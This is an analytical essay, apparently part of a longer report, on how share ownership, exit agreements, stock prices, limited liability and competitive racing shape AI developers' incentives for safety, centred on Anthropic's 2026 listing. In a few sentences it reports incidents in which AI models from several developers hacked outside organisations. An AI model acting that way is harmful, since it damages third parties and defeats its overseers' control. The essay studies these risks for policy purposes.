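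Owning shares can encourage staff to favour either speed or caution. Suppose a pause would cut the share price by 20%, while releasing the model at once carries a one-in-ten chance of an accident that makes the company worthless. An employee who cares only about money would prefer the release, since its expected loss is 10%. If the chance were one in three, she would prefer the pause. Neither calculation includes harm to people outside the company. Shares give staff a reason to prevent accidents that would ruin the company, but no extra reason to prevent accidents whose victims cannot make it compensate them.

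The selection effect that Oyer and Schaefer found could make this problem worse, because a company that pays largely in shares appeals most to people who expect the price to rise and gives those who think it should slow down less reason to join. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of the present staff have arrived since then, when its growth was already obvious. Many of them may also have come because of its reputation for safety, and the two motives conflict only when a decision requires choosing between safety and a higher share price.

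So far there is little direct evidence that Anthropic's staff have put the share price first. The company restricted its Mythos model while its employees held valuable shares, and no large staff protest followed. But the shares were not yet publicly traded, so employees could not see how the market price responded to the decision.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Share-based pay can also make people afraid to criticise their employer. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Those who refused risked losing vested equity. At the time this equity consisted of profit participation units, which gave staff a claim on profits under the capped-profit arrangement.

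Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left the company without signing its non-disparagement agreement. He said the equity he expected to lose by not signing made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would make that choice, and outsiders cannot know how many people signed and kept quiet.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take vested equity back. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their units, and it released most of them from the promise. Altman may well be right that OpenAI never used the provision, but the threat of losing equity could still have kept former staff silent.

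OpenAI could also put pressure on former staff through its control over tender offers. CNBC reported in June 2024 that the company could exclude them from these sales, and that it had capped their sales in some offers at $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current staff. Since the units had no other regular market, losing access to the sales could be nearly as bad as losing the units. OpenAI later promised to treat both groups alike. Also in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked developers not to withhold people's vested economic benefits in retaliation for criticism about risks.

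Some of Anthropic's severance agreements had also barred people from disparaging the company, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He said Anthropic would not enforce this against anyone raising safety concerns. The terms were milder than OpenAI's because people who refused to sign gave up an extra payment, whereas OpenAI's leavers stood to lose something they had already earned.

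A developer can pay staff in shares without such agreements, and a legislature could ban the agreements. OpenAI's conduct is therefore a stronger reason to limit what employers may put in contracts than to abolish share-based pay.

### When staff can sell freely

Defenders can reply that employees find it easier to leave and speak out when they can sell their shares. An Anthropic employee with $10 million of vested shares could have sold $1 million worth on the first day of trading, enough to live on for several years even after tax. Once she has sold, her former employer has no control over the money.

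If she keeps all her shares and her criticism of the company lowers the price by 1%, she loses $100,000. Under OpenAI's old terms, an employee with the same wealth could have lost all $10 million.

Selling also leaves the staff who stay with a smaller financial interest in the company. If the same employee sells 45% of her shares by early 2027, a 20% fall in price costs her $1.1 million instead of $2 million. But new hires receive grants, and existing staff may receive more as their old ones vest. A company that wants its staff to care less about its share price would have to give them fewer shares or let them sell sooner, and either would give them less reason to stay.

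The freedom to leave can also make the developer's own decisions worse. If the most worried employees sell their shares and go, the public may hear more about the risks, but the people still making decisions will be less worried on average.

### Giving the shares away

Anthropic's founders offer a different answer to the charge that wealth will distort their judgement. All seven have pledged 80% of their personal Anthropic equity to charitable causes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Their shareholdings, as listed in Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO: Who owns the company and who really calls the shots?*, total about 1.7 billion shares, worth $141 billion at the offer price. The pledges are therefore worth about $113 billion and would leave each founder with roughly $4 billion.

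If the share price fell 20%, each founder would still lose $800 million of what they keep. That loss would hardly change how any of them lives, which counts in their favour. But a pledge doesn't change anyone's wealth until the donor hands over the shares, and the founders have a reason to keep some of theirs, because a founder who sells too many can lose membership of the company that controls the founders' special voting share.

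About half of Anthropic's employees take part in an employee donation scheme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Those who joined before May 17, 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one they give. Those who joined later can pledge up to a quarter, which Anthropic matches one for one. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's contribution could reach $53 billion.

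These gifts reduce an employee's personal interest in the share price, but they may increase her total interest in it. Suppose a long-serving employee has $10 million of vested shares and pledges half. Anthropic adds $15 million, so her chosen charities can expect $20 million. If the price falls by 20% before the transfer, she loses $1 million and the charities lose $4 million. If she cares about those charities as much as about her own money, this is a $5 million loss to her, compared with $2 million if she had pledged nothing.

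The same problem affects Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, to which the company has committed 5% of its shares. According to UA.News, the fund's stake can grow by another two percentage points each time the company's valuation rises by more than 50%. The first threshold is about $124.50 a share, and at that price the extra shares would be worth more than $40 billion. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the staff's money will go to effective altruism organisations, which try to do the most good with their resources, and to research on AI safety. Some of the groups best placed to criticise Anthropic could therefore be hoping for a high share price. Charities can reduce the conflict by selling shares as soon as they receive them, but this doesn't help while they are still waiting for a donation.

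Pledging shares to charity also gives staff some influence inside the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that employees other than the founders can hold Class E shares, which carry votes on limited matters but no claim on profits. thezvi reads the registration document as saying that these votes are distributed almost entirely in proportion to the shares staff have pledged. On that reading, the votes go mainly to people who plan to give away much of their wealth. This seems better than giving them to the largest private holders, although the pledgers' causes would also gain from a higher share price.

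### What a nonprofit can offer instead

A nonprofit cannot give its staff shares in itself, but it can pay high salaries. OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was still purely a nonprofit, according to a tax filing that The New York Times reported in 2018. American law requires a charity's pay to be reasonable, judged partly by what similar employers pay, which allows large salaries but hardly a $100 million windfall.

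In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about setting up AI safety organisations, Carol, who favours for-profit companies, argued that they can hire better people because they can offer equity and pay market rates with less scrutiny. A grantmaker at the philanthropic organisation Longview replied that nonprofit pay could rise if donors have much more money to give, and noted that the head of the Gates Foundation earns $1.7 million a year. He accepted that nonprofits would struggle to match equity, but doubted that their founders need more than a few million dollars a year.

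The gap was much smaller when most of today's rich employees were deciding whether to join. Anthropic's valuation has risen about 24-fold since March 2025. Ignoring dilution, a grant now worth $10 million would have been worth around $400,000 then, and a well-funded nonprofit could have offered that sum in cash over four years. Some recruits would have preferred the cash, giving up the chance of a windfall to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing. Hiring is harder for a nonprofit today because Anthropic can offer shares that staff will be able to sell on a stock exchange.

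Other rewards can partly replace shares. A nonprofit can let researchers publish, give them computing time for their own projects, or promise a cash bonus for reaching a safety goal. In the same discussion, a supporter of for-profit companies suggested prizes for good work already done and budgets that successful people could give to other projects. These would reward achievement without depending on a share price, but somebody has to judge the work and can be slow or wrong. A nonprofit can also set up a company and give staff shares in it, as OpenAI did in 2019 with its profit units, but then its staff have the same interest in a high valuation.

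Anthropic's listing may even make it easier for nonprofits to recruit. About 2,800 people now hold more than $10 million each, and as they sell their shares, many will be able to work for an ordinary salary, or none, if they think the work matters more.

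## What a share price tells managers, and what it leaves out

Defenders of stock markets argue that managers need a share price because it combines facts and opinions that no single person has, and because a falling price exposes bad management while there is still time to correct it. Nonprofits and state laboratories have no share price, so if the argument is right, their managers lack a useful source of criticism.

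### How prices gather information

The argument draws heavily on the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which is about how an economy can use knowledge scattered among millions of people. In Hayek's example, if a source of tin disappears or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and other users economise without needing to know which happened.

A share price can combine knowledge scattered among many investors. One may have talked to Anthropic's customers and another may understand the supply of chips, and both affect the price when they trade. But the price doesn't show why it changed, which managers usually need to know. If Anthropic's shares fall by 10%, its managers should respond differently depending on whether investors dislike its latest model or are worried about interest rates.

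Finding information also costs money. Suppose an analyst spends $2 million interviewing companies that use Claude. She can recover the cost only if she trades before the price reflects what she has learned. If prices reflected all information immediately, nobody would pay for research, and prices would then have no research to reflect. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), concluded that prices can only partly reflect costly information.

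In their model, research can predict one part of a share's return but not the rest. Some traders pay for the research and others only watch the price. Random changes in the supply of shares prevent the second group from working out exactly what the first group knows. Traders switch between the groups until both do equally well, at which point the price reveals this fraction of what the researchers know:

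1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here c is the cost of research, a is traders' aversion to risk, and n is the variance of the predictable part of the return divided by the variance of the unpredictable part. Suppose e^(2ac) − 1 is 0.1. If research can resolve half the uncertainty about a company, n is 1 and the price reveals 90% of what researchers know. If it can resolve only a sixth, n is 0.2 and the price reveals half.

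Anthropic is probably closer to the second case. Its value in late November was about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Most of that value depends on profits many years away, which even a diligent analyst can hardly predict.

*Market Liquidity and Performance Monitoring* (Holmstrom and Tirole, 1993) shows that a share price contains information about performance that nobody can extract from a firm's current or future profits. Shareholders can use the price to monitor managers, and tying managers' pay to it can improve their incentives. The price contains more of this information when the shares are liquid, meaning easy to trade in large amounts. Concentrated ownership makes shares less liquid and so weakens the monitoring. According to a Tel Aviv University teaching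 note on the paper, monitoring also has a cost, because speculators profit at other shareholders' expense and investors therefore pay less for the shares when the company first sells them.

Anthropic's shares were liquid from the start, although the company had offered only a small fraction of them to the public. Investors traded $86 billion of them on the first day, according to The Irish Times. Shareholders cannot vote the founders out, but the founders' large stakes give them a personal reason to watch the price.

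There is some evidence that managers learn from share prices. Chen, Goldstein and Jiang, in *Price Informativeness and Investment Sensitivity to Stock Price* (2007), measured how much private information a price contains in two ways, by how far the share moves independently of the market and by the estimated probability that an informed investor is behind a trade. Firms that scored higher on these measures adjusted their investment more closely to their share price, even after the researchers allowed for what managers already knew. Learning was only part of the explanation, because a high share price also makes it easier for a firm short of money to invest.

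Managers can also misread share prices. When investors withdraw money from mutual funds, the funds sometimes have to sell shares, which lowers prices for reasons unrelated to the companies. Between 1996 and 2011, American firms' investment responded to such changes in their competitors' share prices. An AI developer that watches Anthropic's shares to judge demand for AI could likewise mistake this kind of fall for weaker demand.

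### Private valuations compared with a daily price

Before it listed, Anthropic had a new valuation only every few months. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) put the company's valuation at $61 billion in mid-2025. Semafor's *Anthropic agreement with Nvidia and Microsoft raises AI ‘circularity’ concerns* (2025) reported that it reached $350 billion that November, when Microsoft and Nvidia announced investments. In May 2026 it reached $965 billion.

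A few buyers negotiate such a valuation, and they may want more than the shares. Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud services as part of the November deal, so Microsoft had a reason to accept a higher price than an investor with nothing to sell to Anthropic would. People who think a private company is overvalued can decline to invest, but they have no easy way to bet against it. Bad news may not affect the valuation until the next funding round.

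Private investors can ask for confidential documents and question managers at length before they commit billions, while a listed company's shareholders mostly see what it publishes. A daily share price reflects more people's opinions, but many of those people know less about the company than private investors do.

### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell sharply before the sale, according to The Paypers (2026). In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought it might be worth up to $2 trillion. After a company briefing on its finances later that month, they lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on Nasdaq, then fell 6.4% on November 5, and estimates dropped to $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion.

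The offer price of $83 valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that staff and others have yet to receive. Press reports that leave those shares out give a lower figure. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* dates the share price's lowest point to November 25, and *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), from the German investor site AktienCheck, gives most of the later prices.

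| Date in 2026 | Share price | News around that time |
|---|---|---|
| November 18 | $83.00 (offer) | Anthropic sets the price above its first range of $70 to $78 |
| November 19 | $111.50 (open), $97.17 (close) | Trading begins while the wider Nasdaq market falls |
| November 20 | $88.91 (close) | Technology shares fall in several countries |
| November 24 | About $76 (midday low) | The shares fall below the offer price for the first time |
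| November 25 | $73.85 (low) | No clear cause |
| November 27 | $91.88 (close) | The shares recover |
| November 30 | $106.45 (close) | Anthropic announces a training delay and joins the MSCI indexes |
| December 3 | $121.04 (close) | Technology companies, including Anthropic, back new encryption standards |
| December 4 | $126.00 (close) | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI missed revenue targets |

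Anthropic's managers could learn most from the fall in October. Investors had just seen more of the company's finances and cut their highest estimate by at least 25%, so they had probably expected better figures. The fall in November followed a drop in the whole market and was much less informative about Anthropic.

The jump at the start of trading is also hard to interpret. About half the institutions that applied for shares had received none, so many buyers who had missed out were entering the market at once. Four trading days later, the price had fallen by a third. Peter Andersen, a fund manager, told The Straits Times that the offering had probably been overpriced and that "real price discovery" was now under way.

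Anthropic's share price may have been more informative on November 23. American technology shares had their best day since April 2025 after the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Nvidia rose by 31%, but Anthropic slipped. The Straits Times noted that Huang favours open-weight models, which users can download and adapt, and that his return could increase competition for Anthropic. If this prospect worried investors, the price contained a useful warning. But Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 13% the next day, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause.

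On December 4, Anthropic's shares fell to $111.52 on the report about OpenAI, then rose as high as $128.27 within hours. According to AktienCheck, traders first saw weak demand for AI, then an opportunity for OpenAI's main rival. A manager would have drawn opposite conclusions from the morning and closing prices.

Anthropic's shares rose 71% between their low on November 25 and the close on December 4, adding roughly $700 billion to its market value, although the company had not yet published a quarterly report since listing. Analysts' target prices ranged from $105 to $300 (Zoller, 2026, *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus*). In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic shares slip 5% after record $107.3 billion IPO*, investment manager Jordan Watson called Anthropic the most transparent real-time signal of the "AI risk trade". If he is right, the share price may be more useful for judging investors' mood about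 AI than the company's managers.

These shares often moved independently of the market, which would be a sign of private information under Chen and colleagues' method. In a newly listed company, it could equally happen because few shares are available and large buyers arrive at different times. The price should become a better guide once Anthropic has published several sets of results. If its shares then trailed those of similar companies for a year, its managers would have good reason to ask why.

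### Harm that shareholders do not pay for

Even if investors were perfectly informed, a share price would reflect only what shareholders expect to gain or lose. Suppose investors knew that a developer worth $1.5 trillion had a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The expected harm is 1% of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion. But the owners can lose only their shares, so their expected loss is 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion, which is 1.5% of the expected harm.

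This risk would lower the price of an $83 share by 83 cents, less than Anthropic's shares have often moved in a day. If the company had to bear the full $1 trillion, the share would be worth about $28.

The difference exists because shareholders have limited liability. They can lose what they paid for their shares, but if the company cannot pay its debts or compensate its victims, nobody can take the shareholders' houses or savings. This rule makes it much easier to raise capital, because few people would put $1,000 into a company they did not control if they could lose everything they owned.

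In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed that a party has too little reason to take care if it is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay all the compensation a court might order. Such a party ignores the part of the harm that it could never pay for. Suppose the developer could spend $50 billion to halve the risk of disaster, which would reduce the expected harm by $500 billion. The shareholders' expected loss would fall by only $7.5 billion, so they would be $42.5 billion better off if the company did not spend the money.

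A judgment-proof company also has little reason to insure itself. A fair premium for full cover would be $1 trillion, but the cover would protect shareholders from an expected loss of only $15 billion.

### Putting the harm into the price

Most harms are much smaller than $100 trillion. If one of Anthropic's models caused $10 billion of damage, the company could pay from its cash. Investors have to allow for that cost if victims can show who caused the damage and the law makes the developer responsible. Proving who caused the damage is often a bigger obstacle to compensation than the developer's ability to pay, especially when a criminal has used the model and several developers sell similar ones.

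The choice of liability rule matters for larger harms. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless. Shavell found that a negligence rule can induce proper care from some companies that have too little money for strict liability to do so. In the example, a precaution that halves the risk saves shareholders $7.5 billion under strict liability. Under a negligence rule, the same precaution saves them $15 billion if it frees the company from liability altogether. But a court would have to decide what counts as reasonable care for a technology that few people understand.

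A government could also require developers to buy insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more, which would raise those developers' costs before any accident. However, if a company worth $1.5 trillion caused a $100 trillion disaster, $100 billion of cover would increase the amount available to pay for the damage to only $1.6 trillion, even if the company kept its full value after the accident.

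Regulation depends less on a company's ability to pay, because a regulator can act before the harm occurs. In a November 30 essay, Amodei proposed mandatory testing and a power to block models whose safety has not kept pace with their capabilities, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If releasing an unsafe model carried a 50% chance of a six-month ban on all sales, Anthropic's expected loss would be about $17 billion, equal to its revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Shareholders might care more about the risk of a ban than about the 1% chance of ruin, although a ban would cost far less than $100 trillion.

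Customers can also punish a developer by switching to a rival. A bank will avoid a model that deletes its records, but it has less reason to avoid one that helps somebody else attack a hospital. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists Anthropic's disclosure on July 30 that its systems had hacked three organisations. Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was roughly equal to its revenue in the whole first half of the year. It might have grown faster without the incident, but customers clearly did not leave in large numbers.

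### Shareholders who own other companies

Many shareholders would bear some of the outside harm through their other investments. For example, if the disaster took $20 trillion off the value of other listed companies, a pension fund that owned 0.1% of every listed company would lose $20 billion on them, compared with $1.5 billion on its shares in the developer.

The fund should therefore want the developer to take more care than its founders might. Halving the 1% risk would be worth a total of $107.5 billion to shareholders with portfolios like the fund's, compared with $7.5 billion to people who owned only the developer. The diversified shareholders would support the $50 billion precaution, but they would still undervalue it because they ignore deaths and losses among people who own no shares.

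A fund's interest in reducing the risk that an AI developer poses to its other investments does little to change the developer's share price. Selling its shares in the developer wouldn't reduce that risk, so the fund has no reason to value them at less than the profits it expects from them. To reduce the risk, it would have to influence the company, and at Anthropic the founders, who have most of their wealth in that one company, can outvote it.

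Index funds have even less influence over the price because they have to buy whatever is in their index. JPMorgan estimated that they would need about $12.7 billion of Anthropic's shares when it joined the Nasdaq 100, according to AktienCheck, though others gave much lower figures. Funds that own the whole market may not want AI developers to be cautious anyway, because they also hold shares in Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, which earn more when those developers expand quickly.

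### How investors have reacted to incidents and delays

There appear to be no published event studies of AI safety incidents in 2025 and 2026. An event study compares a share's price movement after some news with the movement expected from the rest of the market. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares when they disclosed in July 2026 that their models had hacked other organisations. Google and Meta disclosed similar incidents, and Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, were listed, but both companies earn so much from advertising that any effect on their share prices would be hard to detect.

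Investors also cannot react to what they don't know. KTVU reports that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies the previous May. Anyone who bought Alphabet shares in between had no public account of the incident. Required disclosure and published reports by outside evaluators would help, because traders could use the findings without paying for the research.

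Tallarita predicted that Anthropic's share price would react when a safety decision hurt profits, and the company's announcement on November 30 was the first chance to test this. Amodei said the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and he called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The shares rose 15.9% that day.

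AktienCheck thought investors saw the delay as a sign of strength, but other news could explain the rise. Anthropic published research on encryption that day, and UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start* reports that the investment bank Baird recommended the shares with a target price of $125. Funds that follow the MSCI indexes also had to buy the shares. However, MSCI had announced Anthropic's addition 11 days earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*, which weakens this explanation because traders could have bought in advance. Shares can also fall when they join an index. SpaceX's fell by nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

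A small penalty for the delay could easily have gone unnoticed. If Anthropic received all its future profits six weeks late and investors discounted future money at 10% a year, its value would fall by a little over 1%, or about $1 a share, whereas the shares rose by $14.57. At most, this shows that investors did not punish a short delay enough to outweigh the day's good news. They might react quite differently to a long delay that let a rival overtake Anthropic.

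Investors could also pay less for shares in a company they expect to be cautious. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some might discount the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The strong demand for its shares does not rule this out, since investors might have paid even more for an ordinary company with the same business.

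## How competition for profit can reward speed over caution

A developer that delays an AI model while its rivals continue may lose its lead without making the public any safer. Mathematical models of such competition help separate the effects of profit from those of rivalry in general.

### A simple model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

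When μ is low, teams differ little in capability, so skipping precautions can easily decide the race. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. Each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with probability s in either case and the team then gets 1 rather than 1 − e. Its gain is therefore εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. This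 costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result and also give formulas for races in which teams know more. The table applies all these formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety chosen when no capability is known | Risk of disaster in that case | Risk if each team knows its own capability | Risk if all teams know every capability |
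|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous with more teams, more enmity and more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader takes more risks when it sees a rival close behind. Two teams with moderate enmity are perfectly safe only if they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to this level of ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers can compare test scores within days of a release, so the last column is probably the better guide.

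### What profit adds to the race

The profit motive raises e most when the winner takes most of the market. For example, a developer's shares might be worth $1.5 trillion if it wins, $500 billion if a rival wins, and nothing after a disaster. An owner who cares only about the shares loses two-thirds of their value if a rival wins, so e is 0.67. With μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, two such teams would each choose a safety level of 0.75, and five would each choose 0.3.

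If an owner also counted $100 trillion of harm to other people, a rival's success would still cost her $1 trillion, but this is only about 1% of the difference between the best outcome and the worst. Her e would therefore be about 0.01, and even a hundred teams with such owners would choose complete safety. Limited liability spares shareholders from paying for that harm, so it makes the race more dangerous.

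Some enmity has nothing to do with profit. A founder who owns no shares but believes that a rival would misuse advanced AI may have a level of enmity, e, close to the maximum of 1. Commercial rivalry can also be fairly mild, because several developers can earn money at once and some investors own shares in more than one of them.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), economist Li Gan tries to quantify the commercial part of the pressure to move fast. Gan models three labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. Each lab also bears only a third of the extra danger it creates,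 because a catastrophe would ruin all three.

| Situation | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each takes account of all the danger it creates | About 37 months | 33% |
| Labs ignore part of the danger, but speed wins no prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the commercial contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the possible reduction. If the labs already take account of all the danger, removing the contest lowers the risk only from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the same possible reduction. Neither figure is right by itself because the two forces multiply each other, so Gan averages them to get 65%. The average falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%.

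These percentages are much less informative about real companies than they look. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and set the strength of the contest to produce that share, rather than measuring how much the market rewards an early arrival. Any other motive for hurrying, such as fear of a rival's intentions, would therefore appear in the results as a desire for the prize. The common rule also nearly halts capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power, partly because the model assigns no value to what customers would gain from better AI.

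Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Part of the reason is that a firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a disaster.

### When profit-seeking companies would slow down

A disaster that destroys a company ends its profits, so owners have some reason to slow down if their rivals do too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

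Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, examine when two such firms would stop. Each firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does, but the more advanced technology puts both at risk. If each can see immediately when the other stops, competition pushes the technology only up to a definite limit. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. Both may keep going until there is a disaster if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, or if each thinks its rival is probably the sort that never stops.

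This seems to contradict the finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous. The main difference is that Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. Real developers can respond, which favours the later model. The kind of information also matters, because news that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop, but news that a rival is close behind can make it riskier. Even in the later model, somewhat better monitoring can do harm when trust is moderate, because each firm waits to see the other stop first.

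*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race if the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

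In this model, owners would accept a surprisingly high risk of disaster. If racing makes both firms' profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than pacing would, the firms are better off racing unless it carries a risk of disaster of about 10% a year or more. At 5% a year, which adds up to a 39% chance over a decade, both would race even if they trusted each other completely. They would do so because they count only their own profits and ignore everyone else's losses, not because they fail to coordinate.

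Gan suggests that the race could also end if every lab published its capability research at once, because none could get ahead and each would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But a company that published everything would give away much of what its investors had paid for, so it is unlikely to do this voluntarily.

Competition can also make a company wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that an advantage for the first to launch can cause firms to release AI too early, but also that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's mistakes. This second effect is only partly reassuring, because some firm still has to release its AI first.

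There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

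The researchers had expected players facing a 90% maximum to be more careful than those facing 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, seeing the opponent play unsafe nearly doubled the odds of doing the same. Players also seemed to take more risks when they fell behind, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them. Because every pair competed for the same rewards, the experiment cannot show whether larger profits would have made people more reckless.

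### Pressures inside the company

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* why rewarding the measurable part of a job can backfire. An engineer might divide her week between adding features, which her manager can count, and looking for rare but dangerous behaviour, which he cannot measure. If he pays her $1,000 for each feature, every hour she spends looking for dangerous behaviour costs her money, and raising the bonus makes this worse. He may do better to pay her a fixed salary, even though he can easily count features and she would respond strongly to a bonus.

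A developer can count its revenue, test scores and releases, but not the accidents its staff prevented. Nonprofits can have the same difficulty, since one that promotes researchers for their publications will get less of the work that nobody publishes. Companies also measure profit, which managers and investors find especially hard to ignore.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue that commercial incentives have distorted research. They classified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems of AI in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice. But the share was only 6% at the universities, which have no AI products to protect. Companies control the data needed to study these problems, which may explain some of the neglect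 at universities. Safety and reliability work also made up a larger share of company papers than of university papers, which suggests that companies do not avoid the subject altogether.

Managers also have to impress investors. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) shows that this pressure can damage a company even when investors are not fooled. Suppose investors expect every manager to add $10 million to this year's profit by cutting useful work, so they subtract $10 million from whatever she reports. If a manager cuts nothing, her company will look $10 million less profitable than it is. So she makes the cuts, investors correctly adjust for them, and the company loses useful work for nothing.

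AI releases could work the same way. If investors expect a new model every few months, they may think a developer that spends longer on testing has failed in its research. The developer can explain the delay, as Anthropic did in November 2026, but a developer whose research really had failed could give the same explanation.

Many managers say they would sacrifice some long-term value to improve short-term results. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% said they would cut spending in areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and about 55% said they would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value.

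It is harder to show that the stock market causes such behaviour. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared listed American companies with unlisted ones of similar size in the same industries. The unlisted companies invested roughly twice as much relative to their assets and responded more strongly to new opportunities. The difference in responsiveness was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news. However, Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021) used American tax returns and found that listed companies invested more, particularly in research.

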